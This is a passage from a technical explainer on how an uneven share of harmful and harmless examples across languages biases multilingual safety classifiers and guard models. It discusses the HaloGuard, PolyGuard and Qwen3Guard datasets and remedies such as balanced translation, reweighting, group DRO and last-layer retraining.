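| Polish | 11.4% | 26.2% | 79.3% |

Only the last column should be high. The model flags as much profane hate in Hindi as in Italian, but three times as many positive statements, so it separates the two less well in Hindi. In Arabic, it flags more than in Italian in all three columns, which looks more like an upward shift in scores.

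Label skew in the fine-tuning data can't directly explain the Arabic or Hindi results, because that data contained neither language. It doesn't explain the Portuguese results either. About 32% of the Portuguese training tweets were hateful, against 42% of the Italian ones, so learning those base rates would have lowered the Portuguese scores, but the model flagged more in Portuguese in every column. The datasets came from different teams, and differences in what they collected or counted as hate may matter more here than the proportion of hateful tweets.

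Röttger and colleagues warn that scores are not strictly comparable across languages, because the test cases aren't literal translations. The Hindi cases are also in Latin script, as many people type Hindi online, so these figures may not apply to Hindi in Devanagari. A native-written test shows whether a classifier correctly labels plausible text in a language, but a gap between two languages can come from the classifier, the cases or both.

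RTP-LX, a collection from 2024, combines the two approaches. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes it as about 1,000 prompts, some professionally translated from English and others written by hand to suit a particular culture. Unlike Multilingual HateCheck, it is meant to provoke language models into toxic answers. The study scored those answers with Perspective in 17 languages. Perspective is fairly safe for comparing a model's answers in one language before and after training, but a ranking of languages by toxicity would include Perspective's own scoring differences between languages.

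For a new classifier, the easiest way to find a language effect is a paired test on a few thousand ordinary texts, with translation in both directions to guard against softening. Native speakers should read the pairs with the largest score differences, since some will be mistranslations, and add cases that no translation would contain. Even if the effect is large and well checked, the test doesn't show what caused it. To attribute it to language-label skew, a developer also needs the number of training examples for each combination of language and label and, ideally, a second model trained on a balanced version of the data.

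## How can training data be built so that language does not give away the label?

A classifier's offset for a language depends on the share of positive examples in that language's training data. If this share is the same in every language, the offsets are the same too, and knowing the language no longer helps to predict the label. The share doesn't have to be half. For example, a dataset has no language-label skew if 35% of the prompts in each language are harmful.

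Within each language, documents with the two labels should also be alike in topic, style and origin, or the classifier can learn those differences instead of its target. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained classifiers to pick out high-quality web text, using equal numbers of good and ordinary documents in each language, so language did not predict the label. But the good documents came from curated collections, such as exam questions and chatbot training data, and the ordinary ones from a raw web crawl. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have learned the formatting of the curated collections rather than quality.

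### Dropping, collecting or translating

The quickest way to give each language the same share of each label is to drop surplus examples, as Schwenk and Li did with the Reuters stories. In the running example, the company has 4,500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in Hindi, and 500 harmful and 4,500 harmless prompts in English. Keeping 500 prompts of each label in each language leaves 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts. The company could also keep all the English prompts, of which 10% are harmful, and match that share in Hindi with the 500 harmless prompts and 56 of the harmful ones. That leaves 5,556 prompts, but only 556 of them are harmful, compared with 1,000 in the smaller set.

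Neither dropping examples nor repeating scarce ones helps when a language has no examples of a label. Turki and colleagues repeated positive documents up to three times in languages that had few, so 10,000 documents could count as 30,000. Copies correct the proportions, as a larger weight in the loss would, but they add no content.

Collecting native examples adds content in the words that real users choose. The company would need 4,000 more harmless Hindi prompts and 4,000 more harmful English ones. Harmless text is easy to find, but a random sample will be about topics like cooking and football, while the harmful prompts are about weapons and fraud. Adding harmless text on sensitive topics is also risky without harmful text on the same topics. *HaloGuard 2.0* relabelled 19,033 borderline English responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The guard's false positive rate halved,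 but the share of harmful text it caught fell by 17 percentage points. The paper concludes that the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

Harmful native prompts are harder to get, because few people write them and native speakers have to label them. A language model could write them in Hindi, but its Hindi may not read like a native speaker's. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found that text from two multilingual models resembled translated text to some degree in all five languages tested, and more so outside English.

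Translating both classes is cheaper than collecting new examples and wastes less data than dropping existing ones. If a developer translates a whole English dataset into Hindi, the Hindi version has the same topics and the same share of harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* is the most detailed account of a guard model built this way.

### How HaloGuard 1.0 pairs and translates its prompts

The early version of this guard scored a Chinese remark about nice weather as unsafe because its developers had translated only the harmful prompts. This is an easy mistake to make if you think of translation as another way to disguise a harmful request, like writing it backwards. The developers' remedy was to include each language in both harmful and harmless prompts.

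The new data are first written in English. The developers wrote a "constitution" of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories, which describes what the guard should block and which similar requests it should allow. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart together. The counterpart keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible, but has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as legal, historical or journalistic work. In a pair about arson, both prompts might mention accelerants and ignition points, but one person wants to start a fire and the other wants to learn how investigators trace one. The model imitates real prompts, so the two are also alike in length and tone.

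The developers used the same disguises, such as role-play or a text encoding, in examples with either label, so that a disguise does not predict the label. They then used language models to translate the basic pairs, without role-play or similar framings, into 46 other languages. The two examples in a pair about arson now differ mainly in what the person wants, in Chinese as in English.

Pairs alone might not have fixed the error on the weather remark, because even the harmless half of a pair is about a dangerous topic. The dataset therefore also contains everyday prompts about topics like cooking, school and travel, which make up 21% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data.

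Translation models tend to turn slang and fragments into polished sentences. If that happens more often in one class, a classifier can use polish as a clue to the label. The developers therefore had the model identify the style and tone of each English prompt before writing a translation that kept them. They also gave the model separate instructions for each language on script, politeness and loanwords.

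The choice of translation model could also give away the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* used different models for different language groups, with a backup for when the main model returned an error. If errors were more common for harmful prompts, the backup would have translated a larger share of the harmful class, and its style would be a weak sign of harm. The paper doesn't report how often the backup was used.

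### How filters bring the skew back

When a translation model refuses a prompt, it sometimes writes the refusal in the target language. One Swahili refusal got past a check for English refusal phrases and entered the data labelled as harmless. The developers then compared the encoder representation of every translation with those of 16 typical refusals and discarded anything with a similarity above 0.72. Real refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95, and genuine translations scored 0.40 to 0.61.

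Another filter catches repetitive output, a problem that affected over 27% of one model's Yoruba translations. For texts of at least eight words, it divides the number of different words by the total and discards anything below 0.40. "Go now go now go now go now" has two different words out of eight, so it scores 0.25. The filter also discards texts in which any two-word sequence occurs four or more times.

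The intent check, which did so badly on Amharic, rejects harmful prompts whose translations have become softer, vaguer or only a summary. The developers don't apply it to harmless prompts because a softened harmless request is still harmless. Those labels do stay correct, but the check removes softened translations only from the harmful class, so the wording can again hint at the label.

Losing a fraction r of a language's harmful examples multiplies the odds of harm in that language by 1 − r, which adds ln(1 − r) to the offset. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes losses of 5% to 20% from refusals as typical, and these shift the offset by −0.05 to −0.22. If the Amharic check had been left on, it would have shifted the offset by −3.4.

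The shift within one topic can be larger than the average across topics. If a translation model refuses to translate half of the harmful prompts about chemical weapons into Swahili, but none about fraud, the odds that a Swahili prompt about chemical weapons is harmful are halved. The guard could then learn to treat questions about chemical weapons as safer in Swahili than in English.

When a filter removes a harmful prompt in some language, the developer can simply remove its harmless counterpart too. This discards 5% to 20% of the counterparts but keeps harmful and harmless prompts balanced within every topic. The HaloGuard developers apparently didn't do this, since they say the released data still has the skew from refusals.

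### Is the released dataset balanced?

*HaloGuard 1.0* puts the balance of harmful and safe prompts at approximately 1:1 within each language, with refusals as the only source of remaining skew. Its own breakdown of the data contradicts this. The last column divides the odds of harm in English by the odds in each group:

| Language group | Harmful | Harmless, sensitive topic | Harmless, everyday | English odds relative to group |
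|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 46.7% | 7.9% | 1.0 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 53.7% | 21.0% | 2.4 |
| Indic | 28.7% | 55.4% | 15.9% | 2.1 |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 50.5% | 21.8% | 2.2 |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 44.6% | 28.7% | 2.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 49.0% | 20.9% | 1.9 |
| Low-resource African | 36.1% | 47.4% | 16.5% | 1.5 |

The odds that a prompt is harmful are 0.254/0.746 = 0.34 in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 0.454/0.546 = 0.83 in English, about 2.4 times as high. The "1:1" ratio may cover only the pairs, not the everyday prompts. If so, it roughly holds for English, where 45.4% of prompts are harmful and 46.7% are harmless but on sensitive topics, but Chinese, Japanese and Korean still have more than two harmless prompts on sensitive topics for every harmful one.

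Refusals can't explain a gap of this size. The filters would have had to remove 53% of the harmful prompts to turn equal numbers into 25.4% and 53.7%. Refusals are also most common in low-resource languages, yet the African group has the largest harmful share of any translated group. The developers had switched off the intent check for some of these African languages, so the check may have removed many harmful prompts in other languages. Their limits on the number of examples per subcategory may also have contributed to the gap.

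The developers also set their target of 35% harmful prompts for the dataset as a whole. They met it, but 45% of the English prompts were harmful, compared with about 29% of the translated ones.

The remaining skew is far smaller than in the early version. If each group in the table counts as one language, a language-only baseline would have an AUC of 0.60 on this dataset, compared with 0.90 in the running example. The skew is also reversed, since English is now the language with the most harm.

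Even so, a ratio of 2.4 is probably large enough to matter. Alibaba's Qwen team reports in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, starting from equal numbers, made their guard model more permissive and moved some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. The difference between English and Chinese in the HaloGuard data is slightly larger than that.

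### False positives after the change

The high false positive rates for Indic and Southeast Asian prompts were measured after the change, and *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the fix as "only partial". It doesn't report these rates for the early version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The larger model, with five times as many parameters, lowers the rate only from 68.5% to 60.7% for Indic prompts and from 62.7% to 52.6% for Southeast Asian prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* uses the same groups and confirms that on this benchmark "Indic" means Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means Thai.

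The text of *HaloGuard 1.0* makes the result for Chinese, Japanese and Korean look worse than it is. It compares their false positive rate of 22.5% with an English rate of 4.3% from a different set of benchmarks. On the same benchmark, the English rate is 22.1%. The guard therefore no longer seems to penalise these three languages relative to English, which is the best evidence that the remedy worked. A direct check would score ordinary remarks, like the one about the weather, in all 46 languages, but the developers don't report one.

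The developers want to fix the problem with Hindi by adding more and cleaner harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Adding more may not help, because the Indic languages already have the largest share of such prompts, 55.4%. Bad translations in the benchmark are an unlikely cause. The benchmark comes from *PolyGuard* (2025), a project that built a guard and a dataset for 17 languages, and its human annotators scored the Hindi translations 84.7 out of 100, the highest of any language.

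The multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0*, another guard by the same developers, also has trouble with Hindi and Thai. They trained it mainly on the PolyGuard dataset. It flags 4.7% of safe answers in English, 12.8% in Hindi and 10.0% in Thai. It misses 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 22.2% in Hindi and 12.0% in Thai. The two guards have different training data but start from the same small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. This suggests that the base model is weak in Hindi and Thai, which balancing the labels can't fix.

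### When translation becomes the new clue

In the running example, the company could translate every Hindi prompt into English and every English prompt into Hindi. That doubles its data to 20,000 prompts and gives it 5,000 in each language-label cell. The languages are now perfectly balanced, but the origins of the prompts are not:

| Language and origin | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, original | 4,500 | 500 |
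| Hindi, translated from English | 500 | 4,500 |
| English, original | 500 | 4,500 |
| English, translated from Hindi | 4,500 | 500 |

If a classifier can tell original Hindi from translated Hindi, it can learn that original Hindi is harmful 90% of the time. Real Hindi speakers write original Hindi, so their prompts would get an offset of 2.197, the same as before the translation. If the classifier recognises the origin only 90% of the time, the offset for a prompt that looks original is ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. At 75% it is 0.85, and at 50%, which is guessing, it disappears. Neither a test on held-out data with the same mix of origins nor a count of examples per language and label would reveal the problem.

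Classifiers can recognise translations very well in long texts. Valentini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features such as sentence length, common function words and sequences of word types. On European Parliament passages of about 2,000 tokens, these classifiers distinguished original from human-translated text with 99.8% accuracy in German and Spanish. Accuracy was 87.5% in Pashto, where they had much less data and used Wikipedia passages of only ten sentences. Most prompts are even shorter, so a guard model would probably be worse at recognising a translation from a single prompt.

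These accuracies may reflect differences between the articles as well as traces of translation, because the original Pashto texts came from the Pashto Wikipedia and the translated ones from the English Wikipedia. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) showed that neural classifiers trained to detect translations can partly rely on topic, which is one reason Valentini and colleagues used surface features. This is a serious confound for research on translation, but a guard model trained on such data has a problem either way, because a difference in topic gives away the label just as well.

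*HaloGuard 2.0* provides closer evidence, although it concerns text from different language models rather than translations. Its developers tested their guard on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful, and counted a pair as correct if the guard flagged only the harmful answer. At first it got 13.9% of the pairs right. After they trained it on new pairs, in which one model had written the safe answers and another the harmful ones, it got 88% right, but its F1 on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The developers attribute part of this mismatch to the guard recognising which model had written an answer, and they now have the same model write both halves of each pair. By the same logic, a dataset shouldn't combine original text in one class with translations in the other.

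The company can solve its problem by balancing the labels within each row of the table. Keeping 500 prompts in each of the eight cells leaves 4,000 prompts, twice as many as it would have if it only dropped examples and translated none. Half of the 4,000 would be translations, which add less variety than 2,000 new prompts would. The HaloGuard developers instead avoid the problem by starting with English prompts for both classes, so both the harmful and the harmless prompts in every other language are translations.

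Translating both classes can still change the task. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) studied sentence-pair datasets such as XNLI. If the two sentences are translated separately, the same English word may become two different words, which reduces the overlap between the sentences, and models are very sensitive to that overlap. By accounting for such effects, Artetxe and colleagues improved the best results on XNLI by 2.8 to 4.3 points, depending on the method. HaloGuard's pairs could have the same problem. If "accelerant" becomes one Hindi word in the harmful prompts and usually another in the harmless ones, the words the pairs were meant to share will distinguish the labels.

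A guard trained only on translations is also poorly prepared for how people actually write. The HaloGuard developers asked for Hindi in Devanagari script and ruled out the Latin-script mix of Hindi and English that many people type. They acknowledge that the guard only partly covers such text.

### PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard

PolyGuard's developers combined translations with real conversations. Their training set has 1.91 million examples, some translated from an English safety dataset and others from collections of real exchanges with chatbots. To see what each part contributes, they trained the same models on one part or both:

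| Base model and training data | F1, PolyGuard's own benchmark | F1, other multilingual benchmarks | Unsafe texts caught, third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, translations | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5, real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5, both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3% |
| Ministral, translations | 84.3 | 73.9 | 77.1% |
| Ministral, real conversations | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.8% |
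| Ministral, both | 83.4 | 73.9 | 77.3% |

*PolyGuard* concludes that combining translations with real conversations is the most robust approach, but the evidence for this is modest. Outside PolyGuard's own benchmark, adding real conversations to the translations changed these two models' scores by at most 1.5 points, and each result comes from a single run. The last column counts only unsafe texts, so a guard could also score higher there by flagging more texts of every kind. Real conversations still seem worth including, because translations alone leave out how people write in their own language. But if the real conversations in a language are mostly harmless and the translations mostly harmful, combining them recreates the skew in origins.

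The project also checked whether translation changed the labels. For each of 16 languages, three people judged 50 texts in both English and translation. Agreement between the majority labels for the two versions ranged from 0.76 in Japanese to 1.0 in French, Spanish and Swedish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators agreed with each other much less, scoring only 0.34 to 0.48 on the English versions. So translation rarely changed the label, and most of the uncertainty was already present in the English texts.

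The quality of the translations depended heavily on the translation model. GPT-4o rated 1,691 of 1,725 Hindi prompts from TowerInstruct as bad, but only 69 from NLLB. TowerInstruct doesn't support Hindi, but it did better than NLLB in Chinese, so a developer needs to choose the right model for each language. Filtering the translations afterwards may matter less. When the developers removed low-quality translations from the training data, it helped one of their two larger models and hurt the other. A filter can also easily remove more of one class than the other, so a developer should count the examples of each class in each language before and after filtering, and leave the filter out if it makes no clear difference to the results.

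The Qwen team used over 1.19 million prompts and answers for Qwen3Guard, some written by people and some by language models, and translated content into 15 more languages. They checked the translations for mixed languages, had a model judge them, and reviewed a random sample by hand. Like HaloGuard's developers, they paired safe and unsafe prompts, such as "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb". This pair teaches the guard that "make" is harmless, but the guard can still predict the label from "bomb". HaloGuard's pairs include the dangerous word in both prompts, so they are better at preventing keyword shortcuts. The two designs work equally well at preventing language shortcuts, as long as both prompts in each pair appear in every language.

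In the Qwen3Guard data, an answer's label may be confounded with the type of model that wrote it. Models trained to be safe rarely produce harmful answers, so the team got those from base models, which haven't had that training. It also used ordinary chat models to write answers. If most of the safe answers come from chat models, the guard can learn to recognise a base model's style, much as the HaloGuard 2.0 guard apparently learned to recognise which model had written an answer. Translation might blur these differences in style, possibly more in some languages than in others.

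Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 of them account for about 95% of its training data. For most of the others, the guard has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists each language's share of the prompts and answers, but not how many are unsafe in each language, so outsiders can't calculate the offsets as they can from the HaloGuard 1.0 breakdown. The PolyGuard dataset is available, so anyone who trains on it can first count the harmful and harmless examples by language and origin.

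## Can reweighting help when the data cannot be rebuilt?

If the company with the 10,000 prompts can't collect or translate any more, it can still change how much each prompt counts in training. Jung and van der Plas do this with per-language class weights, which multiply the loss on each example by a number that depends on the example's combination of language and label.

### Making the labels count equally in each language

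The weight for label c in language l is

w(c, l) = n(l) / (C × n(c, l)),

where n(l) is the number of examples in the language, C is the number of labels, and n(c, l) is the number of examples in the cell. With 5,000 Hindi prompts and two labels, the 500 harmless ones get a weight of 5,000 / (2 × 500) = 5 each, and the 4,500 harmful ones get 5,000 / (2 × 4,500) = 0.556. Both labels then have a total weight of 2,500. In English it is the harmful prompts that get 5 and the harmless ones that get 0.556.

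With these weights, a model can't lower its loss by using the language alone. If it gives every Hindi prompt the same probability p of being harmful, its average loss is −0.5 ln p − 0.5 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. In log-odds, the weights add ln(0.556/5) = −2.197 to the Hindi offset, which cancels it exactly.

Ordinary class weights, which many training libraries offer, are based on label counts across all languages combined. The company has 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, so both labels get a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 5,000) = 1 and training doesn't change. If the totals were uneven, the weights would move every language's offset by the same amount and leave the gap between languages unchanged.

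Per-language weights make harmful texts count for half of every language. To keep the dataset's overall share of harmful texts instead, a developer can multiply each combination of label and language by P(label) × P(language) / P(label, language). If 35% of the whole dataset is harmful, harmful texts then count for 35% of every language. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for resampling, with the source of a text in place of its language. In the running example, the two formulas give the same weights.

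Weighting makes the data less informative, because 500 prompts now carry half the weight of Hindi and any oddities among them matter more. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

5,000² / (500 × 5² + 4,500 × 0.556²) ≈ 1,800.

The 5,000 Hindi prompts therefore carry about as much information as 1,800 equally weighted ones. This is better than dropping the surplus harmful prompts, which would leave 1,000. Collecting more harmful Hindi prompts would hardly help, because with 500 harmless prompts the effective size stays below 2,000 however many harmful ones the company adds.

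### What the weights did for mBERT and XLM-R

Jung and van der Plas trained both of their encoders on the skewed reviews and sentence pairs again, this time with the weights:

| Model and task | Accuracy, balanced data | Accuracy, skewed data | Accuracy, skewed data with weights | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, XNLI | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.795 | 44% |
| mBERT, reviews | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.569 | 54% |
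| XLM-R, XNLI | 0.829 | 0.812 | 0.828 | 94% |
| XLM-R, reviews | 0.596 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 80% |

For mBERT, reweighting recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The percentages recovered for XLM-R are much higher, but it had lost only 1.0 to 1.7 points, so chance variation of a few tenths of a point would change them a lot.

A smaller effective sample probably doesn't explain why mBERT recovered only half of the lost accuracy. The skew was moderate, so the weighted sets still carried about as much information as 430,000 sentence pairs and 525,000 reviews. Reweighting may instead have removed only part of the offset. In the two-class model described earlier, the accuracy loss grows with the square of the offset, so recovering half the loss would mean that the offset had shrunk by only about 30%. The weighted model's predictions in each language would show whether this happened, but the study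 reports them only for the unweighted model.

Reweighting also generally lowered the language probe's accuracy. For mBERT on reviews, accuracy fell from 0.847 to 0.709, compared with 0.613 after balanced training. On XNLI it fell from 0.928 to 0.585, slightly below the balanced model's 0.615. The exception was XLM-R on reviews, where accuracy rose from 0.381 to 0.412, but the same model's accuracy on Wikipedia articles fell from 0.744 to 0.503.

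The SHAP values also improved. Words with no bearing on the label again had almost no influence in any language. Informative words still had less influence than in the balanced model, but the reduction no longer differed between languages. Jung and van der Plas tried only one weighting scheme and note that newer ones might do better.

### Sampling each cell equally often

A developer can change how often the model sees each cell instead of changing the loss. To fill each place in a training batch, the program picks one of the four cells at random and then a prompt from that cell. A batch of 32 prompts then has 8 from each cell on average. An ordinary random batch would have only 1.6 harmless Hindi prompts on average, and about one batch in five would have none.

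Balanced sampling and weighting give the same average update, but weighting makes the updates noisier, since one batch may contain several prompts with a weight of 5 and another may contain none. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Upsample or Upweight?* for datasets with much more data in some languages than in others. They also trained a translation model on 56 million English-Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English-Romanian ones. Sampling Romanian more often, instead of weighting it more heavily, reduced the variance in the size of the updates from 2.25 to 0.62, and the model learned faster. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss.

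Strong oversampling can also cause overfitting, as it did on the Romanian examples when the larger language was French. *Upsample or Upweight?* proposes oversampling heavily at first and later returning to the natural proportions. That suits languages of unequal size, but it would be a mistake for language-label cells, because the second phase would bring back the skew and teach the model the offset.

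### Training on the worst cell

Weights and balanced sampling both fix in advance how much each cell counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts this during training, giving more weight to the cells where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to large neural networks. The program measures the average loss in each cell and multiplies the cell's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, uses them to update the model, and repeats the process.

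A model that outputs 0.9 for every Hindi prompt and 0.1 for every English one has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 in the two common cells and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 in the two rare ones. If all four cells start with a weight of 0.25 and η is 1, one update raises the rare cells to 0.45 each and lowers the common ones to 0.05 each. In practice η is often closer to 0.01, so the weights shift gradually.

The groups have to be cells, meaning combinations of language and label, rather than whole languages. A classifier that labels all Hindi prompts harmful and all English prompts harmless is right for 90% of the prompts in each language, so a program that compares the two languages has no accuracy gap to correct.

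### Retraining only the last layer

A less demanding option is to retrain only the final classification layer. The developer trains the whole network on the skewed data as usual, then freezes everything except that layer. Next, the developer runs a small held-out set, with equal numbers of examples from each cell, through the frozen network and trains a new final layer on the resulting representations. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as "deep feature reweighting". The company could do it with 100 held-out prompts per cell, 400 in all.

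Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, that retraining the last layer brought clear gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training data. A less balanced set made the model worse, so the gains came from the better balance rather than from the second round of training. They were testing earlier reports that retraining helped even when the held-out set had the same skew as the training data. Using two image datasets and two text datasets, they varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately for the original training and for the retraining.

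The method also assumes that the frozen network has learned to represent the target and that the problem is the weight the last layer gives to language. If the shortcut kept the network from learning about harm, as in the small network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, a new last layer has little information about harm to use.

### How the methods compare on text

Tan and colleagues tested these methods on English text, using two kinds of cue in place of language. In three datasets, the cue was the source of the text. One of these combines artificial hate speech with posts from a white supremacist forum. In the other three, the cue was an attribute, such as whether a comment mentions Black people. In the training data, the positive label was four times as common in one group as in the other, and the test data reversed this. They fine-tuned BERT five times per method and dataset.

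The table gives averages over three datasets. The last two columns use the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking measure similar to AUC.

| Method | Accuracy in the worst group, sources | Accuracy in the worst group, attributes | Ranking of all texts together, attributes | Ranking within each group, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Repeating scarce examples | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
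| Dropping surplus examples | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Group DRO | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Simple balancing did better than nearly all of the more elaborate methods in the comparison. The last two columns show that it greatly improved the ranking of all texts together but hardly changed the ranking within each group. This suggests that balancing removes an offset between the groups without changing how the model assesses the content. A classifier that performs poorly in Hindi would therefore probably still do so after reweighting.

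Dropping surplus examples did at least as well as repeating scarce ones, although at this skew it discards 60% of the data. On the source datasets the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs, but on the attribute datasets dropping was clearly better.

The poor result for group DRO is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the toolkit defines groups by source or attribute alone, not by their combinations with the label. It therefore has the same weakness as a program that compares only Hindi with English. Sagawa and colleagues used the combinations and got much better results.

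Retraining the last layer had mixed results in *UNMASK* too. On online comments, it raised BERT's accuracy in the worst cell from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. On sentence pairs, it did no better than ordinary training and lowered BERT's standard accuracy by 3.4 points. *UNMASK* attributes this to cues in the syntax that a new last layer can't separate from the rest. But Tan and colleagues got a large gain on sentence pairs, from 0.36 to 0.60, where the cue was whether the text was fiction. Language, like genre, is a property of the whole text, so the method may work for language too, but this needs to be tested on multilingual data.

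### Why the effect of weights can fade

Reweighting can have almost no effect on a network large enough to fit every training example. Each example changes the model in proportion to its weight times the difference between the model's output and the label. If the model has memorised a harmless Hindi prompt (label 0) and outputs 0.001, a weight of 5 raises that product from 0.001 to only 0.005. The model may still classify new Hindi prompts as harmful.

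Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that loss weights influence a network early in training but matter less as training continues. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show this in a small network that sorts handwritten digits, with 100 images of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without loss weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With them, it had improved on all four about equally by step 70. In their mathematical model, training ends at the same solution with or without loss weights.

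Group DRO has the same problem, since every cell has almost no loss once the network fits all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs in which words like "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction. After long training, group DRO's accuracy in the worst cell was 99.0% on the training data but 66.4% on test data, barely above the 65.7% of ordinary training. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%, though group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

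Developers usually fine-tune text encoders for only a few passes over the data, which may be why the weights worked for mBERT and XLM-R. Developers should apply the same weights to the validation data when deciding when to stop training, because unweighted data with the original skew would favour the version of the model that relies most on language. Dropping surplus examples is safer than weighting if the network might memorise its training data, because a balanced dataset contains no link between language and label.

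### Tiny and empty cells

The smaller a cell is, the more weight each of its examples carries. If the company had one harmless Hindi prompt and 4,999 harmful ones, the harmless prompt would get a weight of 2,500, and the effective sample size for Hindi would be 4. The model could memorise that one prompt. With balanced sampling, the model would see it as often as all the harmful Hindi prompts combined. Tan and colleagues describe the same limit for attributes with many values, where the rarest value determines how much usable data remains. A dataset with 50 languages and two labels has 100 cells, and some are likely to be very small.

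Labelling errors also do more damage in small cells. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of the company's harmful Hindi prompts and 2% of its harmless ones. Then 90 harmful prompts are labelled harmless. They make up about 15% of the harmless Hindi cell, and each has a weight of about 4. Group DRO could make this worse, because mislabelled prompts are hard to fit and keep the cell's loss high. Checking the labels of a few hundred prompts in the rare cells by hand would probably help more than a cleverer weighting scheme.

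Reweighting cannot help when a cell is empty, because the weight formula would divide by zero. The early HaloGuard design, for example, had no harmless Chinese examples to weight, repeat or put into a balanced held-out set. A developer in this position has to find or create the missing examples. If that is impossible, leaving the language out of training removes the false association, but the classifier then has to rely on what it learned from other languages.

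### Texts without a clear language

All of these methods require a language label for each training text, but not for the texts the finished classifier will see. Automatic language identification is good enough for most texts, though very short ones are harder to identify. A prompt that mixes Hindi and English doesn't belong to either language's cell.

A language tag can also be too coarse. Suppose 400 of the 500 harmless Hindi prompts are in Latin script, and the other 100 and all 4,500 harmful ones are in Devanagari. The weights from the formula make the two labels count equally in Hindi as a whole, but within Devanagari the harmful prompts have a total weight of 2,500 and the harmless ones only 500, which leaves an offset of ln 5 = 1.61. Latin-script Hindi, meanwhile, perfectly predicts the harmless label. The developer should therefore count Hindi in each script, and mixed text, as separate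 languages if there are enough examples.

Some methods don't need tags, but they are a poor substitute here. One trains the model twice, giving more weight the second time to texts the first model got wrong. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, this raised accuracy in the worst group only from 0.57 to 0.58 on the source datasets and not at all on the others. Li, Kumar and Pathak instead train a model to generate the texts for each label, then choose the label that makes a new text most probable. On online comments, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 53.3% to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. This second method also wouldn't remove a language offset, because a model that learns to generate the company's harmful prompts also learns that most of them are in Hindi.

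## Can language information be removed from the model's representations?

A developer can also remove language information from the representation that reaches the classification layer, without changing the data or the loss. If the representation contained no information about a text's language, the classification layer could not use language as a shortcut. But a representation can contain this information without the classifier using it, so detecting it with a language probe doesn't show whether the classifier relies on it.

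### Readable does not mean used

Suppose an encoder turns each prompt in the running example into two numbers, the content signal s and a marker m that is 1 for Hindi and −1 for English. The classification layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 1 and 0, the score is s. With weights of 1 and 2.197, it is s + 2.197m, which is the optimal classifier for the skewed data. Both classifiers use the same representation, so a language probe would be right every time in either case, but only the second classifier treats the languages differently.

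For a linear layer like this, a developer can calculate the offset directly by averaging the representations of the same texts separately in Hindi and in English, subtracting one average from the other, and applying the layer's weights to the difference. Here the difference is 0 in s and 2 in m, so the offset is 0 for the classifier that doesn't use m and 2 × 2.197 = 4.394 for the one that does.

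In an October 2026 study, Martins and Dunn could tell some 200 languages apart using any of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The F1 score, averaged over languages, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88, although earlier work had suggested that the middle layers represent meaning largely independently of language. Thai, the only language in the data written in Thai script, scored about 1.00 in every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored between 0.74 and 0.77. The study covers one small model and doesn't test whether a classifier for some other target would use this information.

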